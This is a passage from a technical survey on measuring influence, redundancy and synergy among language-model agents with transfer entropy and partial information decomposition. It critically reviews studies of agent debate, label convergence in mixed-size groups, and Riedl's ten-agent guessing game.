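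None of these experiments tests a scaffold, where the method would have problems that it doesn't have with conversations. A new subagent's context often contains little besides the orchestrator's prompt. Blocking that prompt leaves the scoring model with almost no context, so the subagent's first reply would score high for influence however freely it had interpreted its instructions. Averaging over tokens can also hide influence on a decision. If an order changes only the verdict at the end of a 200-token report, the 1 bit it supplies averages out to 0.005 bits per token.

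The scores also depend on the model that produces them, and Goodall and colleagues advise against comparing absolute values across models. A small model may miss a message's influence on a technical reply that a larger model would detect. They also treat the results as evidence of causal influence only if the conversation's statistics stay the same throughout, no hidden variable drives both speakers, and the model captures the relevant dependencies. The first condition probably fails when an agent moves from planning to coding to testing within a single task.

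### Does transfer entropy measure a transfer?

An older objection, which would remain even if we knew every probability exactly, is that transfer entropy can be the same for orders that give the orchestrator different kinds of control. An orchestrator can state a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", which the subagent copies, or it can write "keep" or "reverse", as in the exclusive-or case. With random orders, the transfer entropy is 1 bit in both cases. But to get the verdict "unsafe", the orchestrator only has to ask for it with the first kind of order, while with the second it must first find out the current verdict.

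Williams and Beer split transfer entropy into two parts: state-independent transfer, which is the unique information that only the source carries about the target's next state, and state-dependent transfer, which is the synergistic information that source and target carry only in combination. Conditioning on the target's past removes the information the two carry redundantly, as Schreiber intended, but it also adds the synergistic information. They prove that a controller can have perfect control without observing the target's state if and only if state-independent transfer alone gives it perfect control.

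The difference between state-independent and state-dependent transfer matters in real data. In one of his original examples, Schreiber found that transfer entropy between a sleeping patient's heart and breathing rates was larger from heart to breath over much of the range he examined. Williams and Beer split this transfer and found that the state-independent part was consistent with 0 in both directions. All of the detectable influence depended on the state of the target, and heart rate affected breathing most when the patient's chest volume was low.

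James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, accept transfer entropy as a reduction in uncertainty but reject the word "transfer". They argue that information flows from one process to another only if its cause lies solely in the first process's past. In the exclusive-or case, the bit is attributed to whichever agent the observer learns about second, so they conclude that it belongs to neither alone. They also use the last case in the table above, where the plain measure gives 0 although A helps to determine everything C does. Conditioning restores the missing bit there but again attributes it to a single agent.

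One answer is that "transfer" was meant more broadly. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* defines it as the information a source provides about the target's next state in the context of the target's past. Under that definition, the synergistic part belongs in the total as long as the source is known to be one of the target's causes. Even with this definition, an overseer cannot tell from the total whether the orchestrator can force a verdict without reading the current one.

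*Hidden Structures of Information Transport Underlying Spiral Wave Dynamics* (2016) cites the critique but keeps transfer entropy, arguing that the equations it studies avoid such cases. It is safer to check for them, as *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) does by comparing transfer entropy with a version that excludes synergy. If the two are equal, there is no synergistic effect. This check seems necessary for language-model agents, because instructions such as "fix the second problem you found" can't be interpreted without the recipient's past.

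Two of the critics helped develop the version without synergy. In *Modes of Information Flow*, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018) borrow an idea from cryptography. They count information as flowing from source to target if one party who sees the source's past and another who sees the target's present could agree on a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper knows the past of the rest of the system, including the target's own. The rate at which the two parties could produce such a key is hard to calculate, so the measure uses an upper limit, which is the smallest conditional mutual information over all possible ways of blurring the eavesdropper's knowledge. They call this intrinsic flow. Subtracting it from the transfer entropy gives the synergistic flow, and subtracting it from the delayed mutual information gives the shared flow. The copied verdict has 1 bit of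 intrinsic flow, and "keep or reverse" has 1 bit of synergistic flow.

This works well for the pure cases, but the measures disagree on intermediate ones. For the subagent that obeys half the time, the transfer entropy is 0.31 bits. The method of James and colleagues classifies 0.19 of those bits as intrinsic and 0.12 as synergistic, while the original measure of Williams and Beer classifies all 0.31 as synergistic and none as unique. Williams and Beer's measure treats the smaller of the two agents' contributions as redundant, and at p = 0.5 the order and the last output are equally informative, so neither has a unique contribution. This happens even though the two are statistically independent and the subagent copies the order whenever it obeys. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) reports the same oddity in a similar example. At one setting of another example, the original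 measure and its proposed replacement give opposite answers, with one finding only state-dependent transfer and the other only state-independent transfer.

The dispute matters less for measuring individuality than it might seem, because an order whose effect depends on the subagent's state can add as much to non-closure as one whose effect does not, and transfer entropy correctly counts both. The split between the two becomes important for crediting or blaming a particular agent. It can also be of interest in itself. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) proposes using it to distinguish neurons that compare their input with a prediction from neurons that pass on predictable information.

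### Influence among language-model agents

Two studies from October 2026 use experiments instead of transfer entropy to measure who influences whom in groups of language-model agents. Batra and colleagues let three copies of the same model debate questions with fixed answer options or numeric answers. In the control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. Comparing the debates with this control separates the influence of peers from the benefit of extra thinking time, which an analysis of debate transcripts alone could not do.

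To find out when the influence takes effect, they interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' messages and forced them to answer immediately. When a Qwen3.5-9B agent went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% in the control condition. The gap was smaller for a Llama model (52% against 35%) and similar for a Gemma model (49% against 13%). A debating agent may therefore write much of its reasoning after it has already changed its mind, so its written argument may not show when the influence took effect.

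One measure of influence is the shift in the log-odds between the peer's answer and the agent's own previous one. For Qwen, showing only the peer's answer multiplied the odds of adopting it by about 1.8, and showing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. Labelling the same text as the agent's own earlier opinion instead of a peer's shifted the odds towards it by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on the model, while moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. The scaffold writes these labels, so changing its message format could alter how much its agents influence one another.

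The influence added up over repeated rounds. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth, using the correlation ρ between their errors:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

n is 3 if the agents err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, n was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication. The debaters were therefore acting almost as a single voter. Because the experiment changes only what agents see, it provides much stronger evidence of causation than a trace could. But it covers three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters in one debate format, and since the agents are identical copies, it cannot show whether one kind of agent leads another.

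*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies influence in groups that mix models of different sizes. In its game, 24 agents each remember the last 20 labels they have heard. At each step, one agent says a label and another adds it to its memory. The labels are meaningless strings such as "fmhja", so none is correct. A third of the agents run on a large model, a third on a medium one and a third on a small one, and each agent starts with a memory full of its model's label. In this game, a model has influence if the whole group ends up using its label.

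In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two models, the larger one won between 67% and 83% of the trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. When three models came from different families but were nearly the same size, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, with no clear leader. Winning is a different kind of influence from the kind transfer entropy measures, because it describes which label the group ends up with and not what any single message did.

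The two are probably connected by how strongly each model favors the majority label in its memory. The prompt doesn't show who said a label, so a large model's label cannot be more persuasive than a small one's. Minegishi and colleagues fitted an "assertion strength" to each model in three families. At 0, a model says each label as often as it occurs in its memory, and at higher values it exaggerates the majority. The strength rose with size, from 2.52 for the smallest Gemma model to 3.44 for the largest. In the obedience example, the large model would be a subagent with a low p. It starts with a memory full of its own label and keeps saying it as other labels come in, while the smaller models drift towards it. Transfer entropy should therefore be higher from large models to small ones than in the opposite direction while the group is still divided.

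## How is information measured that agents carry only together?

Transfer entropy measures information from one source at a time, but some information is available only from several sources together. Suppose one subagent has an encrypted file and another has the key. Neither can reveal the contents alone, but together they can, and this is called synergy. If each had an unencrypted copy instead, the orchestrator could lose either subagent and still learn the contents, which is called redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison with letters in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* and point out that classical information theory cannot directly quantify the difference. Williams and Beer (2010) proposed partial information decomposition (PID) in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* to separate the two.

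### Three equations, four unknowns

Let X₁ and X₂ be the states of two agents, the sources, and let Y be the target, which is whatever we want to predict from them. PID divides the information that the sources carry about Y into redundancy (R), the unique information of each source (U₁ and U₂) and synergy (S). These have to add up to three quantities that we can already calculate:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

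I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third shows what they do determine:

S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

Ordinary information theory therefore gives the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the amount of either. This difference is an older measure called interaction information, and Williams and Beer show how it can mislead. It is 0 when synergy and redundancy are equal, just as it is when both are absent. With three sources, it is +1 bit both when all three are copies of the target, where there is only redundancy, and when the target is their exclusive-or, where there is only synergy.

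To solve the equations, someone has to define one of the four quantities. Williams and Beer chose redundancy. For each value that the target can take, they calculate how much each source reduces the surprise of that value on average. They take the smaller of the two results and then average over the target's values:

I_min = Σ p(y) min[I(Y=y;X₁), I(Y=y;X₂)]

A simpler definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), compares only the totals:

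R = min[I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)]

The two definitions can give quite different results. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of three files, A, B or C. One subagent reports whether it is in B, and the other whether it is in C. Each report alone carries 0.92 bits about the bug's location. Whichever file has the bug, either report narrows the three files to at most two, so I_min counts log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.58 bits as redundant. Each subagent also has ⅓ bit of unique information, because only its report can confirm that the bug is in the file it checks. The remaining ⅓ bit is synergy, because both reports are needed to establish that the bug is in A.

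MMI counts all 0.92 bits as redundant because the two totals are equal. It therefore assigns no unique information to either subagent, even though they checked different files, and it doubles the synergy to ⅔ bit.

### Exclusive-or, copies and AND

Three targets with one-bit sources show the range of possible results. In the first and last rows, the sources are independent fair coin tosses. In the middle row, both sources and the target hold the same bit.

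| Target | Total | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ XOR X₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of two identical sources | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ AND X₂ | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows do not depend much on the definition. With exclusive-or, neither source alone carries any information about the target, so R, U₁ and U₂ must all be 0 unless we allow negative amounts. With identical sources, either one gives the whole bit, so the other adds nothing.

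The AND function outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose a scaffold merges new code only if two reviewers approve it, and each approves half the time, independently of the other. The code is merged a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the first reviewer rejects, the outcome is known. If the first reviewer approves, the second decides, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the first vote carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The second vote carries the same amount about each outcome, so both I_min and MMI classify all 0.31 bits as redundant. That leaves no unique information and 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits of synergy. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) points out that interaction information gives only the net value, which here is 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits.

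### Can independent agents be redundant?

The AND row implies that the two votes overlap completely, although the reviewers voted independently. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) rejects this, arguing that two sources can be redundant only if they carry some information about each other. On that view, the redundancy is 0, each vote has 0.31 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.19 bits.

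The opposing view is that the rule itself can create redundancy. When both reviewers reject, either vote is enough to predict that the code will not be merged. Liardi and colleagues trace the idea to *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, which distinguishes this mechanistic redundancy from source redundancy, caused by correlation between the sources.

The three equations allow any redundancy between 0 and 0.31 bits here. Raising the redundancy lowers each source's unique information and raises the synergy by the same amount. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) compares rival definitions on a scale from 0 to 1, with MMI at 1. For AND, I_min and BROJA are also at 1. BROJA is a popular definition that ties a source's unique information to whether the source could help someone make a better decision. I_dep is at 0.26, which corresponds to about 0.08 bits of redundancy and 0.27 bits of synergy.

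Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a method that defines synergy directly, as the most information one could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote on its own. For AND, the best disclosure is whether the votes differ. If they do, the code will not be merged, and if they do not, the outcome is a coin toss. This gives a synergy of 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The synergy of AND is therefore 0.19, 0.27, 0.31 or 0.5 bits, depending on the definition.

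The dispute is even sharper when the target is both bits together, Y = (X₁,X₂). If the bits are independent, each source carries 1 bit about the target, so I_min and MMI give 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Critics object that these measures compare the amount of information each source provides and ignore whether it is the same information. Their proposed identity property requires the redundancy for this target to equal the mutual information between the sources, which is 0 for independent bits. BROJA has this property, so it gives each source 1 bit of unique information.

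The identity property seems less obvious if we relabel the target's four values as A, B, C and D. The probabilities stay the same, but the target no longer has two visible parts, one for each source. Each source rules out two of the four values. Liardi and colleagues report that, for this reason, some researchers accept that independent sources can carry redundant information.

With three or more sources, no better formula can settle the disagreement. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no definition can satisfy both Williams and Beer's basic requirements and the identity property without making some part negative. Suppose three agents hold one bit each, and the third agent's bit is the exclusive-or of the other two. The target is all three bits. Each bit is available from the agent that holds it and from the other two jointly, so the identity property counts 3 redundant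 bits. But the target contains only 2 bits of information, so another part must be −1 bit.

Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, while others give up the identity property. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. This lack of consensus is a more serious problem than choosing units, because whether any synergy is found can depend on the definition used.

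### Two tests for groups of agents

PID can describe change over time if the target is a future state. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies two tests of this kind to groups of language-model agents playing a guessing game. A full decomposition would be impractical for such groups because the number of parts grows so quickly with the number of sources. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18 and four give 166, and Williams and Beer calculate that eight would give more than 5 × 10²².

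Emergence capacity therefore considers agents in pairs. The sources are the present states of two agents, and the target is the joint state of both agents at a later time:

I(X₁,X₂;X₁',X₂') = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The total on the left is the pair's joint autonomy, A*. The pair's score is S, and the group's score is the median of S over all pairs. The test can miss synergy that arises only among three or more agents, but no one has to choose a variable that describes the whole group. Four simple pairs show what the test measures. Each pair starts from random bits in every run.

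| What the two agents do | A* of the pair | S by I_min or MMI | S by BROJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same shared bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both output the XOR of their bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each keep an independent bit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap independent bits | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows support the test. Both pairs of agents have the same joint autonomy, but in one pair the agents duplicate each other, while in the other neither agent's state predicts anything on its own.

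The third row shows a serious problem, because I_min and MMI give the two agents 1 bit of synergy even though they never interact. MMI gives any two unrelated agents a synergy equal to the smaller of their self-predictions, so any two agents with some memory will pass a test for synergy. Liardi and colleagues describe almost the same situation, in which two series depend on their own pasts but hardly on each other, and say that we might expect high unique information and low redundancy there.

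BROJA corrects the third row but not the fourth. Agents depend on each other completely when they swap bits and not at all when they keep them, but their joint future contains the same two bits either way, just in a different order. All 19 measures in the review by Liardi and colleagues are unaffected by such relabelling, so none can distinguish the two rows in this test.

Riedl uses I_min for the main analysis and MMI as a check. MMI never gives a lower redundancy than I_min, and for fixed mutual information, S rises by exactly as much as R. The equations therefore imply that MMI is less conservative about synergy, although Riedl describes it as more conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. In the example of the bug in three files, switching to MMI doubled the synergy.

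The second test, the practical criterion, uses a macro signal V, a single variable that describes the whole group, such as its total error. It subtracts each agent's prediction of the signal from the signal's prediction of itself:

Ψ = I(V;V') − Σ I(X_k;V')

The sum runs over all the agents. Suppose two agents change their bits at random, except that matching bits always stay matched and differing bits always stay different. Let V be whether the bits match. V's current value then predicts its next value perfectly, and neither agent's bit alone predicts it at all, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A positive score is meant to indicate this kind of group-level regularity.

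A negative score indicates much less than a positive one. Suppose ten agents all hold the same persistent bit, and V is that bit. V's current value gives 1 bit of information about its next value, but so does each agent's state, so the criterion subtracts the same bit ten times and Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. This can hide real synergy. Suppose each agent also holds a second, random bit, and together the agents preserve whether the number of 1s among these bits is odd or even. No agent carries this regularity alone. If V includes both the shared bit and the odd-or-even bit, its current value gives 2 bits of information about its next value, yet the score is 2 − 10 = −8. Riedl acknowledges this penalty, as do Riedl and Rosas, who call negative scores inconclusive and mention a corrected version.

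Positive scores also need careful interpretation. Suppose ten agents each keep an independent bit and never communicate, and V is the total of their bits. The total never changes during a run, so its present value carries its full entropy, 2.71 bits, about its future value. Each agent's bit carries only 0.08 bits about the total. The score is about +1.9, much higher than for ten agents in perfect agreement. The agents do jointly carry information about the total that none carries alone, but only because V adds their bits together. The total error of a group of agents with steady individual habits could produce a positive score in the same way.

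Both tests therefore need a comparison with data in which the agents keep their individual patterns but do not coordinate. Riedl makes one such comparison by shifting agents' records in time, which preserves each agent's dynamics but disrupts its alignment with the others. Under a stricter criterion, a macro signal is emergent if it has information about the system's future that the individual parts lack. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous of the tests, but it requires the statistics of the entire system.

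### Agreement, cooperation and the word "integration"

The −9 is a failure only if we expected the test to detect every kind of integration. Agents can be integrated because they behave as one, like the ten that always agree, or because each is useless without the other, like the subagents with the encrypted file and the key. Riedl and Rosas point out that "integration" commonly covers both redundancy and synergy. "Differentiation" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that the agents are independent or that they have complementary roles.

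The difference between redundancy and synergy matters for deciding whether a scaffold is one individual. The debaters in the experiment by Batra and colleagues ended up acting almost as a single voter because they became redundant, so losing one of them would have changed little. A system that depends on synergy can also behave as one individual, but it may fail when it loses a single agent. Calling a scaffold "highly integrated" therefore doesn't show whether it could keep working after losing an agent.

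The O-information is a popular way to avoid the full decomposition. For three variables, it equals R − S, and it extends this balance to groups of any size. It is positive if redundancy dominates and negative if synergy does. It can be calculated without defining redundancy, but it doesn't give the separate amounts of redundancy and synergy. Suppose two subagents read the same one-bit instruction, and each also holds a private bit. The target is the instruction together with the exclusive-or of the private bits. The subagents carry 1 bit of redundant information and 1 bit of synergistic information about the target, so the O-information is 0, the same as for three unrelated variables. Riedl and Rosas advise reporting a measure of overall dependence alongside the O-information and calculating the O-information for individual components, since a single number for the whole system can leave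 out a lot.

Integrated information, which comes from research on consciousness, compares how well the whole and its parts predict their own futures. One common version for two agents is

Φ = I(X₁,X₂;X₁',X₂') − I(X₁;X₁') − I(X₂;X₂')

This measure separates the last two rows of the earlier table, scoring 0 for agents that keep their bits and 2 for agents that swap them. But agents that both output the exclusive-or score only 1, so Φ mixes synergy with the transfer of information between agents. Agents that keep the same shared bit score 1 − 2 = −1, because the formula subtracts their redundant self-prediction twice. For larger groups, researchers must also choose how to divide the system into parts.

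### Synergy between two texts

All these examples use bits, but agents exchange text. Besides semantic transfer entropy, Goodall and colleagues developed a semantic version of PID. They tested it on 325 claims from student essays, each supported by exactly two premises. The premises are the sources and the claim is the target. A language model scores the claim with both premises, with each premise alone and with neither. Because the premises are separate texts, the program can leave one out instead of blocking the model's attention to it. The method defines redundancy with MMI.

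On average, the two premises had 0.63 bits per token of redundancy, 0.32 of synergy, and 0.20 and 0.19 of unique information. The redundancy seems to reflect real overlap in content, because it fell to 0.12 when Goodall and colleagues paired premises and claims at random. The most redundant pair supported the claim that dancing is important in every culture. One premise linked dancing to civilization, and the other was that people dance for entertainment. The pair with the highest synergy, 2.61 bits, supported a claim about the importance of keeping up a higher pace. One premise was that this prevents laziness, and the other was that avoiding sluggishness makes success more likely. These two premises also seem to overlap a good deal in meaning, so it is hard to tell from the examples what the synergy score measures.

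In Goodall and colleagues' own figures, two premises together gave the model an average of 0.34 bits less information than the sum of what each gave alone, and they exceeded that sum for only 32% of the claims. These results contradict their interpretation of the positive synergy as evidence that the joint information is greater than the sum. With MMI, synergy is what the less informative premise adds once the model already has the more informative one, so it would be positive even if the two premises contributed entirely separate facts. The average shortfall grew to 0.87 bits for claims with three premises and 1.41 for those with four, so additional premises mostly repeated what the others had already supplied.

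The main results held with two other language models. The method would also suit an orchestrator's answer based on reports from two subagents, since there too the information comes from two source texts and concerns one target. The parts can be negative, however. In the example about pace, one premise had −0.78 bits of unique information because it made the claim harder to predict. Goodall and colleagues advise caution with small samples for this reason.

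### Should claims of emergence depend on synergy?

Researchers often describe a multi-agent system as emergent or synergistic when it outperforms its members. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims should be grounded in partial information decomposition (PID), with a system's behaviour counted as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They think this would let researchers compare claims about components inside a language model, teams of agents, and people working with AI, where "synergy" currently has different meanings. It would also separate emergence from high benchmark scores, which can depend on how points are awarded.

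Riedl and Rosas think researchers can sometimes identify synergy without calculating a full PID. In a study of people answering questions with an AI system, they instead try to rule out the other three parts. If the AI cannot answer a question alone, its answer has almost no unique information about success. If the person also finds the question very hard alone, there is little redundancy. People still did better with the AI on questions it could not answer alone, and Riedl and Rosas attribute the remaining benefit to synergy.

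Another possible explanation is that the AI merely reminded people of something they already knew. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is synergy by definition, because the knowledge appeared only in the interaction. Their reply is consistent with their definition but makes it very broad, since a printed checklist that reminds someone of something they know would seem to qualify too.

Riedl and Rosas respond to the objection that simpler measures such as mutual information are good enough. They agree that these measures are useful and do not want to replace them, but argue that PID is needed to explain what each one captures. They give much the same answer to supporters of the O-information and integrated information. Other researchers already study interactions among many components with different mathematical tools. Riedl and Rosas reply that those tools describe the structure of an interaction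 but do not classify the information in it as redundant, unique or synergistic. A critic could also say that language-model components, agent teams and human-AI pairs are too different for one theory. Riedl and Rosas think that only experiments can settle this, and they propose several predictions that could fail.

There is a strong case for the vocabulary, since the −9 and the two meanings of "integration" are hard to describe without it. A precise, falsifiable criterion is harder to defend, because two agents that each keep an independent bit are emergent according to MMI but not according to BROJA. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose, but they do not treat this as an objection to the criterion. A score above 0 is also easy to get. In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, BROJA gave both positive synergy and positive redundancy in 91% to 100% of the distributions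 examined. The size of the synergy compared with a suitable baseline is therefore more informative than its presence.

They address much of this in their reporting guidelines by asking researchers to state how they chose the parts, target, timescale and definition of redundancy, and to try an alternative for each. They also warn that synergy in observed behaviour does not show that the underlying mechanism involves many components at once, or that one variable causes another. The alternative definition of redundancy should come from a different family than the first, so that the two can give different results. Liardi and colleagues classify I_min and MMI in the same compact group, and both fail in the same way for agents that never interact. Repeating the emergence capacity test with BROJA would be a better check.

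## What did experiments with groups of language-model agents find?

Riedl's guessing-game study, first released in October 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the most detailed application of these tests to language-model agents. Riedl wanted to know when a group of agents is an integrated collective rather than just a collection. In the main task, ten copies of one model work on the same problem without an orchestrator and without exchanging messages, so the results apply to an orchestrator with subagents only by analogy.

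### Ten agents and a hidden number

In each round, each of the ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see each other's guesses and do not know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

In an example on Riedl's project page, ten agents' guesses must add up to a target of 55. If all ten guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. Agents that react identically will therefore alternate between these totals. One solution is for five agents to guess 5 and five to guess 6, but they have no way to arrange who guesses which number.

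In 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the odds by about 50%. Chance differences between copies of the model probably help break deadlocks.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions, all at a temperature of 1. In the plain condition, the prompt contained the rules, the agent's own history and advice to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that still seems possible. The persona condition added a character to each prompt, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind (ToM) condition, named after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds, kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others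 might guess.

The ToM prompt instructed agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so it requested some of the complementarity that the study later looked for. It also instructed them to think step by step, and the three conditions don't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of thinking about others.

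### Three agents at a time

Riedl recorded each guess as its difference from an equal share of the target. With ten agents and a target of 55, the share is 5.5, so a guess of 7 becomes +1.5. The differences add up to the group's total error, which served as the macro signal V. Because the games are short, the main analysis reduced every variable to two values, high and low.

The study used the two tests from the previous section, the practical criterion and emergence capacity, and added two measures for groups of three agents:

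I₃ = I(X₁,X₂,X₃;V')

G₃ = I₃ − max[I(X₁,X₂;V'), I(X₁,X₃;V'), I(X₂,X₃;V')]

I₃ is the information that three agents' current guesses carry about the group's next error. G₃ is how much more information the three guesses carry than the most informative pair among them. Ten agents form 120 triplets, and the group's score is the median across them.

If three agents all hold the same bit and that bit determines the next error, I₃ is 1 and G₃ is 0, because any pair predicts the error as well as all three do. If the next error depends on whether the number of 1s among their three bits is odd or even, I₃ is still 1, but G₃ is 1 because no pair carries any information about the error. A G₃ near 0 therefore indicates that any alignment is already visible in pairs, with little three-way synergy.

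A positive G₃ is limited evidence because it can occur even when the agents' contributions merely add up. If the target contained three independent one-bit facts and each agent knew a different one, I₃ would be 3 bits and the best pair would have 2, so G₃ would be 1. The true value of G₃ also can't be negative, since learning about a third agent cannot reduce the information from the other two. Estimation errors therefore tend to push the estimate above 0.

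Riedl also tested for differences between agents without using information theory, by fitting three statistical models to the guesses in each group. The first allows guesses to vary only from round to round, the second adds a typical level for each agent, and the third adds a trend over time for each agent. If the second model fits significantly better than the first, some agents consistently guess higher than others. If the third fits better still, agents also differ in how their guesses change during the game.

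### Results that pull apart

The measures do not agree on which condition produced the most integrated groups.

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above its baseline (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Total stability | about 0 | about 0 | above 0 (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

The practical criterion was positive in all three conditions after correction against shuffled data, but the evidence was weakest in the ToM condition. Emergence capacity was also weakest there, and its corrected value was not clearly above 0 (p = 0.099). Riedl's project page describes both measures as significantly elevated in the ToM condition, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

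Total stability, the last row, is I₃ divided by the entropy of the group's error. Riedl and Rosas interpret its rise as a shift from chaotic behaviour to a stable collective state. G₃ did not rise with total stability. G₃ was above its baseline in all three conditions, but it was lower with the ToM prompt than with the plain prompt (p = 0.036) and no different from its value in the persona condition. The ToM prompt therefore made the group's next error more predictable from its members, but the gain seems to have come from alignment already present in pairs of agents.

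Agents differed from one another more often with personas than without, and most often with the ToM prompt. Riedl found no effect of any particular persona, or of how diverse a group's ten personas were, on success, synergy or redundancy. Giving each agent its own label to be consistent with may be enough to make them differ.

The groups' win rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the instruction that produced the "stable" groups did not measurably improve their performance.

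Some of the results also depend on how finely the guesses are divided. When Riedl used three values instead of two and removed linear trends, emergence capacity was significant in the plain and persona conditions but not in the ToM condition (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead used simulated agents that perform only binary search as the baseline, the ToM condition alone was significant (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter and attributes the p-value of 0.991 to sparse data. That may be right, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence when it is the lowest of three, and the other baseline would support the opposite conclusion.

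### How 3.5% of groups can give an overwhelming result

For each of the 600 groups, Riedl calculated a p-value by comparing the group's practical criterion with the values from shuffled copies of its data. About 3.5% of the groups had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value for all the groups was below 10⁻¹⁶.

The two figures are compatible because Fisher's method, which Riedl used to combine the p-values, can find strong evidence across groups that are not individually significant. The method adds up −2 ln p over all groups. Without any effect, the terms average 2, so the total for 600 groups should be about 1,200. A combined p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a total of about 1,650. If every group had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant on its own, but the total would be 1,931, which gives a combined p-value far below 10⁻¹⁶.

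A handful of strongly synergistic groups could not have produced this result. With the 200 shuffles of the main analysis, the smallest p-value under the standard way of counting is 1/201. If 21 groups had that value and the other 579 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the total would be about 1,198, which is no evidence of an effect. (A cruder way of counting allows a p-value of exactly 0, and a single 0 would force the combined p-value to 0 regardless of the other groups' values.) More likely, a large share of the groups scored slightly higher than their shuffled copies.

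Such a shift could mean that weak synergy is common, or that shuffling changes something besides coordination. Even a small bias becomes highly significant when 600 groups share it. A result for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. For that model, 3.3% of groups had p-values below 0.05, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1, which means that the real groups tended to score below their shuffled copies. Most of these groups oscillated, and the practical criterion subtracts shared information once for every agent, so shuffling probably raised their scores by destroying information the agents shared.

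Riedl corrects each score by subtracting the median score of the shuffled data. The highest corrected score is 4.9, but the original criterion cannot exceed the entropy of the group's error, which is about 1 bit, so the shuffled copies of that group must have scored far below 0. A positive corrected score therefore shows that a group scored above its shuffled baseline, but the group may still have failed the original criterion.

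### Did synergy help the groups succeed?

Groups stop playing once they win, so successful groups have less time to develop synergy, and a naive comparison could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had already finished.

Neither quantity predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Since e^0.24 is about 1.27, each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the odds ratio associated with a unit of synergy by 1.27. Riedl takes this to mean that agents need both a shared direction and complementary roles, as studies of human teams have suggested. Riedl also tested whether the ToM prompt improved performance by increasing synergy. The estimated effect was small and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

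The interaction is based on little data, since ten rounds give only nine transitions per pair of agents for estimating a table of 16 possible combinations. The analysis also defines redundancy by MMI, which yields synergy even between unrelated agents.

### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. In the table, each cell gives the plain, persona and ToM conditions in that order.

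| Model | Groups that succeeded (%) | Practical criterion (p) | Groups with differentiated agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 / 14 / 5.5 | 0.011 / 0.233 / 0.068 | 86 / 92 / 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53 / 59 / 61 | 0.002 / 0.001 / 0.006 | 68 / 77 / 86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 / 75 / 71 | 0.215 / 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 / 77 / 86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51 / 71 / 58 | 0.052 / 0.010 / 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 89 / 94 / 97 |

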